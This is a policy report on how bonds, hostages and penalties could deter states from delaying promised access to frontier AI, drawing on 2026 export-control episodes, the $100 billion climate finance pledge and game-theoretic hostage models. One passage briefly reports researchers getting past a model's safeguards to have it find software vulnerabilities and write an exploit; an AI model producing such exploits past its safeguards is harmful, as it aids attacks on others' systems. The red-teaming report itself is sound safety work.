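# Hostages, bonds and penalties for delaying promised access to AI

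## Promised access to frontier AI and why delay pays

Frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, comes from a few companies in very few countries. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, named the United States and China as the main hosts, with companies in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates trying to catch up. Governments elsewhere depend on what those companies sell and on what the companies' own governments let them sell. Under several proposals for governing AI, states without frontier AI would accept restrictions on what they build, and in exchange the states that have it would promise them access to it or a share of the proceeds.

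In this report, the incumbent is the state that promises access to frontier AI, and the excluded state is the one that accepts restrictions in return. The developer, the company that builds the models, is a separate party. No treaty of this kind exists yet, but the proposals are detailed enough to show a weakness in the timing. The excluded state accepts restrictions at the start, and the incumbent provides access later, if at all.

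### What each side gives, and when

The usual precedent is Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", published by Lawfare, applies the idea to AI. Member states would regulate their own frontier AI and share the benefits of safe systems, especially with countries that would otherwise go without. They would also use export controls on chips and cloud computing to stop non-members from undercutting the arrangement.

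Proposals differ a good deal in how much an excluded state would give up. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is one of the stricter ones. A coalition led by the United States and China would cap the amount of computation anyone may use to train a model, track AI chips to verify the cap, and outlaw research that leads towards superintelligence. Members would keep the AI applications they already have. The restrictions would be a large sacrifice for a country that had hoped to grow its own AI industry, which is why *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of such proposals, treats shared resources and technology as a way to bring in states that are not at the forefront.

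A government that signs makes its sacrifice early. It has to halt training runs, register its chips and tell its laboratories what they may no longer study, and its researchers and investors will not wait years to see how things turn out. The incumbent could not keep its promises that early, even in good faith, because some of the promised models do not exist on the day of signing and the profits to be shared have not been earned. If the promise is to lift restrictions later, someone must first decide that lifting them is safe.

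Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined that last decision. Finke surveyed arms-control and environmental treaties, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement, and found that none of them set out criteria for ending the treaty altogether. Mostly they deal with a state that wants to leave before the goal is met. Finke also warns that some actor may spend resources on keeping the limits in place after AI development has become safe. An incumbent whose lead depends on everyone else standing still is an obvious candidate. (The temptation is weaker under a cap that binds the incumbent as well, since it too is then forgoing better models.)

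Dennis and colleagues point out that if frontier states renege, excluded states that had planned around the benefits may end up more vulnerable and more dependent than before.

### Sharing benefits and sharing power

Dennis and colleagues use "benefit-sharing" for efforts to give other countries access to AI's economic or wider social benefits, and they sort the options by stage of production. A frontier state can share the resources that go into AI, which are computing power, data, skilled people and knowledge of training methods. It can share access to finished systems through applications, an application programming interface (API, a connection that lets customers' software use a model on the provider's servers) or open release of the model. It can also share money, such as a portion of company profits or of the tax on them.

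For an excluded state worried about delay, how easily the giver can take back each of these benefits matters more than the stage of production. A provider can cut off API access at any time, but a state that has a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can keep them, just as it can keep money it has been paid. Michel Justen argues in *Sharing the AI Windfall* that promises of revocable benefits need more credibility than promises of irrevocable ones. He says the same of intangible benefits, because a government can tell whether cash has arrived more easily than whether it truly enjoys a security guarantee.

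Justen also separates benefit-sharing, which leaves the balance of power between giver and receiver roughly as it was, from power-sharing, which changes it. Justen's examples of power-sharing include model weights, offensive military technology and a veto over decisions to develop or deploy frontier models. Justen admits that the line is blurry, since a large enough irrevocable payment also shifts power. But the distinction explains a standing disagreement over what would be fair compensation. Suppose the United States wanted China to stop developing its most advanced systems. Because stopping would be so hard to reverse, China would want something in return that the United States could not withdraw, while the United States would much rather offer monitored access that it can switch off.

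Past benefit-sharing gives excluded states some reason to hold out for the stronger kind. In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) point to agreements on genetic resources, under which poorer countries supply biological material for research but usually don't get the resulting products, including pandemic-related ones. They think AI is heading the same way. Their essay mostly asserts this history rather than documenting it, but in the agreements it describes, the weaker side delivers first, which is the order at issue here.

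### What a month of delay is worth

Once the excluded states have complied and the delivery date has come, the incumbent already has most of what it wanted. It would gain little more by handing over the promised access, and withholding that access for another month is attractive for several reasons.

The plainest motive for delay is commercial. Dennis and colleagues observe that the first to deploy a new system can capture market share, and an incumbent country's companies keep that advantage for as long as competitors abroad work with something older. There is also a military motive. When the American developer Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, it claimed that the model could find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than any other. As long as only one country's institutions have such a model, they can fix their own systems while everyone else's remain open to attack.

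Delay also gives the incumbent leverage. Until it delivers a promised benefit, it can demand something more in return, such as a vote or a trade concession that was not part of the original deal. Dennis and colleagues compare control over AI with control over oil or financial infrastructure, which states already use to extract concessions.

These gains may also compound. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites the argument that a small initial lead in AI could grow much larger, because more capable systems help to build their successors. If so, the last month of a delay is worth more than the first. How far this goes is uncertain, and Patell and Guest doubt that any state will gain a decisive advantage over all others. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) claims more broadly that the countries hosting the build-out of data centres will shape who controls AI and what values it carries.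 This is advocacy for one side of a race, but a government that accepts the claim will not rush to share access.

Even a modest delay can eliminate the whole benefit of promised access for the excluded state. Finke estimates that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. With that gap, a model delivered seven months late is roughly what the closest rival could have built itself by then if it had not agreed to stop.

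In Finke's account of a world where states cannot shut down one another's AI development, the incumbent mainly loses reputation by waiting. Stalling, or putting off delivery without openly breaking the promise, damages its reputation less than a breach does. Repudiating a treaty is an identifiable act on a known date, so other states can respond to it together. A government that stalls reaffirms the promise each time it postpones, and each postponement is short and comes with a reason. The excluded state has to decide repeatedly whether another month's delay is worth a quarrel with a government that still holds what it is waiting for. It also can't count on the incumbent's own voters. Patell and Guest doubt that Americans would punish their leaders for breaking promises to foreign adversaries, particularly where the breach seemed to benefit the United States.

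### Delay in good faith

Some delays are justified, so a commitment device should not punish all of them. A model that helps users break into computers or make biological weapons becomes more dangerous as more people get access to it, and a flaw found a week before the delivery date is a good reason to miss the date. Justen notes that Atoms for Peace may have contributed to nuclear proliferation. Dennis and colleagues add that, in models of AI competition, sharing technology can narrow the gap between leader and follower enough to tempt the follower into a race it would otherwise have stayed out of.

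So the incumbent will want to promise access "when it is safe", which makes honest caution hard to tell from stalling, because the incumbent usually has test results that the excluded state lacks. Finke describes a general trade-off between conditions that track the real level of risk, which are difficult to verify, and conditions that anyone can verify, such as a calendar date, which take no account of risk.

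### The withdrawals of 2026

Two episodes in 2026 showed how quickly foreign access can disappear and how hard it is to judge the reasons from outside. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use. Mythos 5, built on the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went to a few partners working on cyber defence. On 12 June the US government sent Anthropic an export-control directive. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive suspended access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. It gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody.

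The government lifted the restrictions for Americans first. On 26 June it allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to "trusted" US organisations. An unnamed source in the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026) put their number at more than 100. The controls ended on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available worldwide again the next day. Anthropic was still working with the government to extend access to Mythos 5 to other American and foreign partners.

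The delay had a real safety finding behind it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that researchers at Amazon got past Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. But the company also reports that several weaker models already on the market found the same vulnerabilities. On that evidence, foreign users posed little danger. However, Anthropic wanted its product back on sale, and in June a foreign government had little other evidence than the company's account.

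Official explanations cited both security and American advantage. A Commerce Department spokesman quoted by Fortune (2026) said the aim was to "ensure America remains the global leader in AI while safeguarding our security". The government also gained from the freeze. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported that the government dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Anthropic says these include expanded early access for government evaluators and a significant allocation of computing power for government testing, partly as an extension of work already under way.

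The British government had felt fairly secure in June. Four days after the order, a minister told the House of Lords that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the state body that tests frontier models, had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to both Mythos and Fable before release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it first. The institute's director wrote to Parliament that no organisation outside the United States had access (quoted in ITPro, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). News broke later that month that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep their newest models from AISI until US authorities had tested them.

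Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports an official's explanation that Washington wanted to review the models and secure American systems before sharing with partners. This is a sensible precaution, but it also gives the United States a head start. The same official called it policy for "every new frontier model". Yet AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in September, which is consistent with that policy only if the American reviewers had finished with Astra by then.

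British officials played the matter down and stressed how closely the two countries were working, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. One would expect this of a state that still hopes for access. It may also have been good diplomacy, because *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reported on 11 October, citing The Telegraph, that the White House had reversed its decision.

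None of this breached an access treaty. AISI's testing rested on voluntary arrangements with the companies, and the US government had not bound itself to let foreigners use Fable 5. Still, the episodes show how much of a model's time as the newest in its line a delay can take up. Mythos 5.1 came out 84 days after Mythos 5, so a nineteen-day freeze took up more than a fifth of that time for Mythos 5. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* recounts that ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, began testing Mythos 5 only after months of talks. By then Mythos 5.1 was out.

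### The parts of a device

Any contract that penalizes delay has to say whether the developer or its government owes the access, or make both liable. In June, Anthropic wanted to supply its foreign customers but its government forbade it, so Anthropic could have cited that order in response to a claim against it alone. If the claim were against the government alone, the government could reply that private companies choose their own customers.

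The agreement also needs to define what will be delivered more exactly than "frontier AI". It should specify which model or level of capability, for which users, for how long, and what happens when a successor appears. Otherwise the incumbent can hand over an old or weakened version on time. The agreement also needs a delivery date. The parties can allow an extension for safety reasons, but someone other than the incumbent should have to approve it, and it should have an end date.

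A trigger is the event or ruling that sets off the consequence. A missed date is easy to observe, while a finding that the incumbent delayed without good cause is fairer but more open to dispute. The incumbent must also have a stake, something it loses if the trigger is met, and its expected loss must exceed what the delay is worth to it. A large deposit is not enough if the incumbent is unlikely to forfeit it.

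Finally, someone must enforce the loss. This may be a bank, a tribunal, or the excluded states themselves if the asset lies on their territory. The enforcer must be able to act against a government that objects, even after AI has made that government stronger.

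## How the $100 billion climate finance promise was missed

At the Copenhagen climate conference in 2009, developed countries promised developing ones $100 billion a year to help them cut emissions and cope with a hotter climate. The promise had a sum and a date but lacked nearly every other part of a commitment device, and the donors were two years late. Several organisations have since counted the money, with very different results, so we can see what the absence of each part allowed.

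### The official count

The *Copenhagen Accord* committed developed countries to "a goal of mobilizing jointly USD 100 billion dollars a year by 2020". The money could be public or private, and could go directly from one government to another or through bodies such as development banks. Governments later extended the goal to 2025.

The donors asked the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, to track the money. It adds up direct public finance from governments, the developed countries' share of what development banks and climate funds pay out, export credits, and private investment that the public money attracted. The totals below come from two OECD publications, *Climate Finance Provided and Mobilised by Developed Countries in 2013‑2022* (2024) and, for the last two years, *Developed countries exceed USD 100 billion climate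 finance goal for third consecutive* (2026).

| Year | Total ($bn) | Against the goal ($bn) |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 52.4 | |
| 2014 | 61.8 | |
| 2015 | no total | |
| 2016 | 58.5 | |
| 2017 | 71.6 | |
| 2018 | 79.9 | |
| 2019 | 80.4 | |
| 2020 | 83.3 | −16.7 |
| 2021 | 89.6 | −10.4 |
| 2022 | 115.9 | +15.9 |
| 2023 | 132.8 | +32.8 |
| 2024 | 136.7 | +36.7 |

(The OECD changed how it measured private finance in 2015, so the first two totals are not strictly comparable with the rest.)

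By the OECD's count, the donors were late but eventually made up the shortfall. Their total for 2020 to 2024 was $558 billion. In 2021 the finance ministers of the Vulnerable Twenty, a group of countries badly exposed to climate change, had asked for at least $500 billion over those five years.

The promise ran through 2025, but the OECD will not have that year's data before 2027. The total may well have fallen in 2025, because the Trump administration halted contributions to international climate funds, as News Times' *Wealthy countries' climate finance hit record high in 2024, OECD says* (2026) noted. Direct public finance had already dropped from $50.2 billion in 2023 to $43.9 billion in 2024, according to Argus' *Rich nations beat $100bn climate finance goal in 2023-4* (2026). A large rise in private investment helped keep the overall total growing in 2024.

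### What counted as climate finance

Loans made up 73% of public climate finance in 2023 and 67% in 2024, according to OECD figures in Free Malaysia Today's *Rich nations topped US$100bil climate finance goal again in 2023, 2024* (2026). The official totals count loans at face value, although borrowers have to pay them back. If a donor lends $100 million on easy terms and the repayments are worth $80 million at market interest rates, the donor has given away $20 million, which is called the loan's grant equivalent.

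Kowalzig, Cherry-Virdee and colleagues (2026) recalculated the totals on this basis for the charity Oxfam in *Climate Finance Short-Changed, 2026 Update*. They also counted only part of the funding for projects in which climate is a secondary aim. Donors label climate as either the principal or a secondary aim of each project, and many then choose what percentage of the funding to report. Canada and New Zealand report 30% for projects with a secondary climate aim, the lowest figure in use, and the Oxfam team's low estimate applies that figure to every donor. The team estimated $31–42.5 billion for 2023 and $32.5–44.5 billion for 2024, at most about a third of the official totals. An earlier estimate in Oxfam's *Climate Finance Shadow Report* put 2022 at $28–35 billion, so by Oxfam's estimates donors missed the goal even in the years when they celebrated meeting it.

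The OECD's totals follow the donors' own way of measuring progress, so Kowalzig and colleagues don't accuse it of an error. Their own figure measures what the finance cost the donors, but a loan can be worth more than that to a government that would have struggled to borrow elsewhere.

Other critics object that donors relabelled aid they were already giving. Mitchell, Ritchie and Tahmasebi (2021), in *Is Climate Finance Towards $100 Billion “New and Additional”?*, compared donors' spending with its 2009 level and concluded that almost half of the OECD's figure was not new. Critics made the same complaint about the 2022 increase, which took donors past $100 billion. According to the Center for Global Development, a think tank, direct climate finance rose by $9.7 billion that year and direct aid as a whole, excluding the cost of hosting refugees, rose by $10.3 billion. But support for Ukraine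 rose by $17 billion, so aid for everything else must have fallen by nearly $7 billion. The think tank estimates that donors diverted at least $6.5 billion from other programmes, according to Carbon Brief's *Rich countries met $100bn climate finance goal by relabelling existing aid*.

Whether relabelling broke the promise depends on how one reads two neighbouring sentences of the accord. One describes the nearly $30 billion promised for 2010 to 2012 as "new and additional", but the sentence about the $100 billion does not repeat the phrase. The Center for Global Development replies that climate agreements since 1992 have consistently required finance to be additional, and that most countries read the two sentences together. Nobody had the authority to settle the matter, so each side kept using its own count.

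### Who owed it

The donors promised the $100 billion jointly, and the climate agreements contain no formula for dividing it among them, so a donor that gave little did not break any promise of its own.

In *A fair share of climate finance?*, a paper for the think tank ODI, Colenbrander, Pettinotti and Cao (2022) calculated each developed country's fair share of the $100 billion. They averaged its shares of the developed countries' combined national income, carbon dioxide emissions since 1990 and population. By this measure, 7 of 23 donors gave their fair share in 2020: Sweden, France, Norway, Japan, the Netherlands, Germany and Denmark. The United States gave 5% of its share. These figures are too low for donors that work mainly through development banks, because they leave out the money the banks raise and lend on top of what governments pay in.

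A later edition of *A fair share of climate finance?* (Pettinotti, Colenbrander and colleagues, 2025), which covers 2023, corrected for that. Fifteen donors gave at least their fair share that year. Norway gave nearly four times its share, and France and Japan gave more than twice theirs, though largely as loans. The United States gave $18.4 billion, about $26 billion less than its share of $44.7 billion. The group as a whole still comfortably met the goal because other donors gave more than their shares.

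No government has agreed to this formula, and a different one would assign the blame differently. Colenbrander and colleagues say they would prefer to use emissions alone. The accord doesn't define "developed country", so ODI used a list from 1992. That list leaves out Qatar and Singapore, although both have higher incomes and higher past emissions per person than half of the countries on it.

### What lateness cost the donors

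Nothing happened when the deadline passed at the end of 2020. The accord set no automatic consequence for missing it, and there would have been little data to base one on at that point, because donors' reports on their direct finance for 2020 were not due at the United Nations until early 2022. The lag has since grown to three to four years under the current rules, according to the OECD's *Climate Finance Provided and Mobilised by Developed Countries in 2013‑2024*. To publish sooner, the OECD asked donors for advance figures, and it had to estimate one unnamed donor's direct finance for 2023 and 2024 itself.

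The donors are usually said to have lost trust. Colenbrander and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the missed payments had given talks on a successor goal "an inauspicious start", and Pettinotti and colleagues say that the collective pledge "corroded trust" by letting some countries sidestep their responsibilities. This is plausible, but neither group measured it. The terms of the successor goal are better evidence of what the donors lost. If lateness had harmed the donors much, one would expect developing countries to have won a stricter promise in the next negotiation.

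At the COP29 conference in 2024, governments set a larger goal of at least $300 billion a year by 2035, "with developed country Parties taking the lead", and called on everyone to help raise $1.3 trillion a year from all sources. The $300 billion is three times the old goal, but only a little over twice what donors reported for 2024. The wording is also looser than before. Kowalzig and colleagues point out that the decision does not specify how much of the money developed countries must provide, or whether voluntary contributions from developing countries count.

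The new goal counts all finance from the development banks, while the old goal counted only the developed countries' share. That change would have added $20.8 billion to the 2024 total without anyone spending more. It also favours the channel that costs donors least. The Oxfam team estimates that the donors' real effort in 2024 was at most 22% of the reported finance from development banks, compared with 64% of direct finance. Pettinotti and colleagues think the new goal is probably on track despite widespread aid cuts, mainly because the banks are lending more. The first official review is due in 2028.

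So the donors paid little for being late, at least in the terms of the next deal. (They might have got away with an even weaker promise had they paid on time, but it is hard to see why.)

The pattern has continued with adaptation finance, which is money for protection against the effects of climate change. In 2021 governments called on developed countries to double it by 2025, which the OECD says would take a rise of more than $5 billion in 2025 alone. Before anyone could know whether that had happened, rich governments committed at COP30 in Brazil in 2025 to tripling adaptation finance by 2035. Oxfam's *Rich countries exaggerating “true value” of climate finance by about $100 billion* reports that they then refused to strengthen the commitment at talks in Bonn in mid-2026. The next conference, COP31, takes place in November 2026.

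### What a bond could have changed

A bond, a sum pledged in advance and forfeited on default, would have given the donors money to lose if they broke the promise. If each donor had to post its own bond, they would also have had to agree on how much of the $100 billion each owed. Under a pooled bond, Sweden would have lost money when the United States fell short.

An individual bond could also have outlasted a change of government. American climate finance grew under President Biden, and his successor was able to cut it because an annual pledge depends on each year's budget. Once a government has handed a deposit to someone else, the next government can't simply decline to pay it.

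The deposit would have had to be very large, though. The United States saved about $26 billion in 2023 by underpaying, according to ODI's formula. If it had expected an even chance of forfeiting its bond, the bond would have had to exceed $52 billion to make paying in full cheaper. The threshold would have been somewhat lower in practice, because part of the money would have been loans that were repaid. A legislature that will not approve a $45 billion contribution is unlikely to approve a larger deposit. The best time to ask for one was probably 2009, when the United States was championing the target and the target date was eleven years away.

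A bond would have worsened the dispute over what counts as climate finance. Donors would have stopped forfeiting money from 2022 by the OECD's count, but would have forfeited some every year by Oxfam's. With tens of billions of dollars depending on the method, they would have had more reason to relabel aid and to lend through the banks. The parties would therefore have needed an exact definition before anyone posted a deposit, and it is doubtful that they could have agreed on one. If they had insisted on one in Copenhagen, there might have been no promise at all. Kowalzig and colleagues report that developed countries strongly resisted a duty to report grant equivalents, and Colenbrander and colleagues call the loose wording about who counts as a developed country "a necessary political compromise".

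A bond also could not have sped up the data, so a forfeit for 2020 could not have fallen due before 2022. The donors could have avoided both problems by promising to pay a fixed sum in cash into a single fund, whose bank statement would have shown the same day who had paid. But they would have given up their freedom to lend, to choose projects and to count private money, and that freedom was much of the reason they found the promise acceptable.

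### How AI access differs from money

A missed payment is about the easiest kind of broken promise between states to remedy. Money is divisible, so a donor that pays 80% has delivered 80% of the benefit, and a penalty can match the missing 20%. A dollar is worth the same whichever donor pays it, so Norway and Japan could make up for the United States. The donors could also have compensated for the delay by later paying the missing $27 billion for 2020 and 2021, with interest.

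Promised access to frontier AI differs from promised climate finance. A French model may be no substitute for an American one. Interest cannot make up for late delivery, because a model loses value as its successors come out. The provider can also withdraw access after granting it. An AI agreement would therefore need a penalty that takes effect within weeks of a missed delivery and still applies if access is later withdrawn.

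An AI incumbent would also have a motive for delay that climate donors lacked, which is to keep its lead over the excluded states. Donors that paid late only kept the use of their money for a while. Excluded states would also have given up more beforehand. The accord set its $100 billion goal in the context of "meaningful mitigation actions", a milder requirement than halting training runs.

Responsibility for a broken promise would be easier to assign in AI than in climate finance, because frontier AI has one or two main hosts, while climate finance had 23 donors. The parties could name the debtor in the agreement, but they would still have to define what it owes, and AI capability is harder to measure than money.

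## How a hostage makes a promise credible

The climate donors had put nothing at risk, so they stood to lose little by missing their date. A hostage is something of value that a party loses if it breaks its promise. Economists usually mean an asset, such as a deposit or a factory, but the word comes from a time when rulers handed over their relatives as security.

### Tying one's own hands

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, argued that a bargainer can gain by limiting his own choices. In his example, a man would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. The seller has no reason to believe him if he just says that $16,000 is his limit. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him, so the seller can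 believe that he won't go above $16,000.

Schelling also pointed out that the seller can defeat this plan by offering the other party to the bet a small sum to call it off, while threatening to sell the house for $16,000 otherwise. At that price the other party wins nothing from the bet, so they do better to take the seller's money. A hostage has the same weakness if someone can bargain with whoever stands to collect it. One remedy is to bet with many people, because bringing them all into the negotiation would cost too much.

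The house buyer binds himself to get a better price. A promise binds the promiser for the benefit of the other party, who would otherwise be afraid to deal with him. No corporation wants to be sued, but as Schelling points out, the "right" to be sued is what lets it borrow money. He also describes a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner but fears that the prisoner will inform on him. If the prisoner has a crime of his own to confess, he can confess it to the kidnapper, who can then safely let him go. (If he hasn't, he may have to commit one on the spot.)

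An AI incumbent is in much the same position as the prisoner, because the excluded states have to act first.

### Pledges of people and territory

The *History of William Marshal*, a thirteenth-century verse biography, describes a famous case in which a hostage failed to secure a promise. In 1152 King Stephen of England was besieging John Marshal's castle at Newbury. John asked for a truce and gave his young son William as a pledge of good faith, then used the truce to bring in men and supplies. When Stephen threatened to hang the boy, John replied that he could make better sons. Stephen let William live. John may have cared that little about his son, but he may also have guessed that Stephen would not carry out the threat, since hanging the boy would not have won him the castle.

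Territory can be a better pledge, because the holder enforces the penalty by staying where it is. After the Franco-Prussian War, the Treaty of Frankfurt of 1871 required France to pay Germany five billion francs. German troops occupied part of France and withdrew in stages as the money came in. France paid for the occupation, so any delay would have prolonged both the occupation and the expense. The last troops left in September 1873, about six months before the final payment was due.

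Dividing the bargain into stages also helped. In another of Schelling's examples, two people each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Whoever gives first has to trust the other to follow. If they split the money into many small gifts and take turns, neither risks more than one gift. Germany and France likewise had only part of the bargain at stake at any time. An AI agreement could partly copy this by having excluded states accept restrictions in steps as access arrives. But a restriction on dangerous training runs may be of little use until it is complete.

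### Williamson's buyer and supplier

Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, used a model of a buyer and a supplier to determine how valuable a hostage should be. He worked through the model again in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985).

The supplier can make the buyer's product with general-purpose equipment, which it could use for other work if the buyer cancelled, or invest in specialised equipment, which makes the product more cheaply but has no other use. It has to invest before anyone knows what the product will be worth to the buyer. Once the buyer finds out, it either confirms the order or cancels.

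In an invented example, suppose the product will turn out to be worth anything from $0 to $100 to the buyer, with every value equally likely. The specialised equipment costs the supplier $12, which it can't recover, plus $20 to run if the buyer confirms. General-purpose equipment would cost $50 to run.

Once the supplier has spent the $12, the two parties do best together if the supplier makes the product whenever it is worth more than $20 to the buyer. The simplest contract, which pays the supplier only for confirmed orders, does not achieve this. The supplier has to charge $40 to break even. At that price the buyer confirms 60% of the time, and a $20 margin on 60% of orders recovers the $12. But the buyer cancels whenever the product is worth between $20 and $40, even though making it would have been worthwhile.

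If the buyer posts a $12 hostage, which the supplier keeps on cancellation, the price falls to $32. The buyer then confirms whenever the product is worth more than $20. If it is worth $21, for example, paying $32 for it means losing $11, while cancelling means losing $12. The supplier recovers its $12 from either the sale or the hostage. The buyer gains an average of $20 per order, compared with $18 without the hostage and $12.50 with general-purpose equipment, so it would offer the hostage without being forced to.

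Williamson writes *k* for the supplier's unrecoverable investment, *h* for what the hostage is worth to the buyer, and *αh* for what it is worth to the supplier, where *α* lies between 0 and 1. Exchange is efficient when *h* = *k* and *α* = 1, meaning that the hostage is worth as much to the buyer as the supplier's investment, and worth just as much to the supplier. He assumes that competition leaves suppliers only breaking even, so any weakness in the hostage raises the price the buyer pays.

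In an access agreement, the excluded state is in the supplier's position. Its unrecoverable investment is the training runs it has halted and the research it has abandoned. The incumbent is in the buyer's position, since it decides later whether to go through with the deal. By Williamson's condition, the hostage should match the excluded state's loss from a delay rather than the incumbent's gain.

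The difference matters when an incumbent delays in good faith. An incumbent that pays for the harm its delay does to others will still delay if it finds a serious enough danger in the model. A much larger forfeit might push it into handing over a model it believes is unsafe. But if a few more months of military or commercial lead benefit the incumbent more than they harm the excluded state, a hostage of Williamson's size will not stop it from stalling. Unless someone can tell good-faith delays from stalling, the parties have to choose which of these mistakes they would rather risk.

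### Hostages that are safe from seizure

Cash is worth the same to both sides, so the holder of a cash hostage may want to keep it. Williamson describes several ways for a supplier to keep a buyer's deposit. It can provoke a cancellation by withholding information or by doing only the minimum the contract requires. It can overstate how much it has spent on specialised equipment. And since no contract covers everything, it can haggle over the gaps.

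An excluded state could try all of these. It might dispute the test results, or refuse a permit for the servers that would run the promised model, and then claim the deposit because the model was late. It might also claim compensation for closing a laboratory that is still operating.

Williamson advises a king who loves two daughters equally, and has to give one as a hostage, to send the ugly one. The king would suffer just as much from losing her, but the holder would be less tempted to find a pretext for keeping her. An incumbent could get the same protection by posting a deposit that would go to a refugee charity if the incumbent defaulted. The incumbent would lose as much as if the money went to the excluded state, but the excluded state would have no financial reason to contrive a default.

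This protection can leave the buyer worse off than having no hostage. Williamson recommends the ugly princess only where the hostage's purpose is to sort good risks from bad ones. If the purpose is to make the supplier willing to invest, what the supplier receives matters a great deal. In the numerical example, a hostage worth $12 to the buyer and nothing to the supplier would raise the price from $32 to about $36. The buyer would gain about $17 on an average order, less than the $18 it gets with no hostage, because $12 is wasted every time it cancels.

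A holder who gains nothing from the forfeit may also fail to enforce it when it is deserved, as Stephen did. Protecting the incumbent from wrongful seizure in this way can therefore make deserved enforcement less likely, unless the forfeit is automatic or an outsider decides when to enforce it.

Williamson also considers a safeguard that nobody has to hand over. A buyer that has spent money on its own specialised sales network will cancel less often, because cancelling would waste that money. Similarly, a developer that has adapted its products to one country's language and laws earns nothing from that work until it sells there. The excluded state can't confiscate this spending, but it also receives nothing if the developer stays away. In Williamson's model, such investments reduce the supplier's risk but don't remove it.

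### Binding, compensating and signalling

*Commitments by Hostage Posting* (Raub, 2009) uses a trust game to distinguish three functions of a hostage. One player decides whether to trust the other, who then decides whether to honour that trust. In the example below, the excluded state is the player who trusts and the incumbent is the player who may stall. Raub states the payoffs in symbols, and the numbers used here are invented.

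| Outcome | Excluded state | Incumbent |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 10 | 10 |
| Agreement, access delivered | 20 | 20 |
| Agreement, incumbent stalls | 0 | 35 |

Without a hostage, the excluded state can predict that if it signs, the incumbent will stall to get 35 instead of 20. So it doesn't sign, and both end up with 10 when they could have had 20.

A hostage makes the incumbent's promise credible if the incumbent would lose more by forfeiting the hostage than it would gain by stalling. In Raub's symbols the condition is K₂ > T₂ − R₂, where K₂ is the hostage's value to the player who posts it, T₂ is that player's payoff from abusing trust and R₂ is its payoff from honouring trust. Here the hostage must be worth more than 15. With a hostage of 16, the incumbent gets 19 by stalling and 20 by delivering, so it delivers. The hostage's value to the excluded state does not affect this calculation.

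A hostage can also compensate the excluded state. Suppose it is worth 12 to each side. That is too little to bind the incumbent, which would still get 23 by stalling. But the excluded state would still sign, because the 12 it would receive is more than the 10 it gets without an agreement. Both sides would then be signing an agreement they expect the incumbent to break. That might satisfy a lender, but it would not satisfy a state that needs the model itself.

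The third function of a hostage is to signal reliability. Raub extends the game so that the trusting player doesn't know whether the other is reliable. Posting a hostage is informative if a reliable player gives up less by posting it than an unreliable one would, apart from the risk of losing it. His example is an employee who moves house to be near a new job. Moving weakens his bargaining position with other employers, which matters only to someone who expects other offers. A deposit that earned no interest until delivery could work similarly, since an incumbent that planned to deliver on time would give up less interest than one that planned to stall.

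A hostage can also be too valuable in Raub's extended game, where a player can behave honestly and still lose the hostage through bad luck. Suppose an honest incumbent has a 25% chance of missing the date, and that the deal is still worth 20 to it when that happens. Stalling now raises its chance of losing the hostage from 25% to 100%, so the hostage has to be worth more than 20 to deter stalling. But if the hostage is worth more than 40, the incumbent expects to lose more than 10 through bad luck and would rather have no agreement. If the chance of an honest failure rises above 40%, no hostage satisfies both conditions. An incumbent that often finds real flaws in its models will therefore need some way to get an extension, or it will refuse to post a hostage.

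Raub and Keren (1993), in *Hostages as a Commitment Device*, derived predictions from a game of this kind and tested them in several experiments. The experiments supported the backward reasoning described above and also maximin play, in which people pick the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Keren and Raub (1993), in *Resolving social conflicts through hostage posting*, ran several more experiments using the prisoner's dilemma, in which both players have a reason to cheat.

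Reviewing these experiments and some later ones, Raub concludes that compensation strongly affects trust and cooperation. This is a little surprising, because in the simple game a binding hostage is enough even if the trusting player would receive nothing from it. People may want insurance because they doubt that the other player will respond to incentives. If governments do too, excluded states will prefer deposits that are paid to them over deposits that go to a charity, even though this gives them more reason to contrive a default. But governments differ from experimental subjects in many ways, so I would not rely heavily on the comparison.

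### Hostages on both sides

An excluded state can cheat too, for example by training a forbidden model in secret. Raub calls an exchange of hostages the obvious remedy where both sides have reason to cheat. *International institutions and the new economics of organization* (Yarbrough and Yarbrough, 1990) applies Williamson's approach to states, which have no common government to enforce their contracts. It treats trade institutions as private ordering, in which the parties enforce the rules themselves. Yarbrough and Yarbrough had written about "hostages" in trade in an earlier article.

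Trade can create hostages. Suppose two countries cut tariffs on each other's goods, and each country's firms build factories to serve the other's market. Either government could then hurt the other by raising its tariff again, so each in effect holds the other's factories hostage, although neither has handed anything over.

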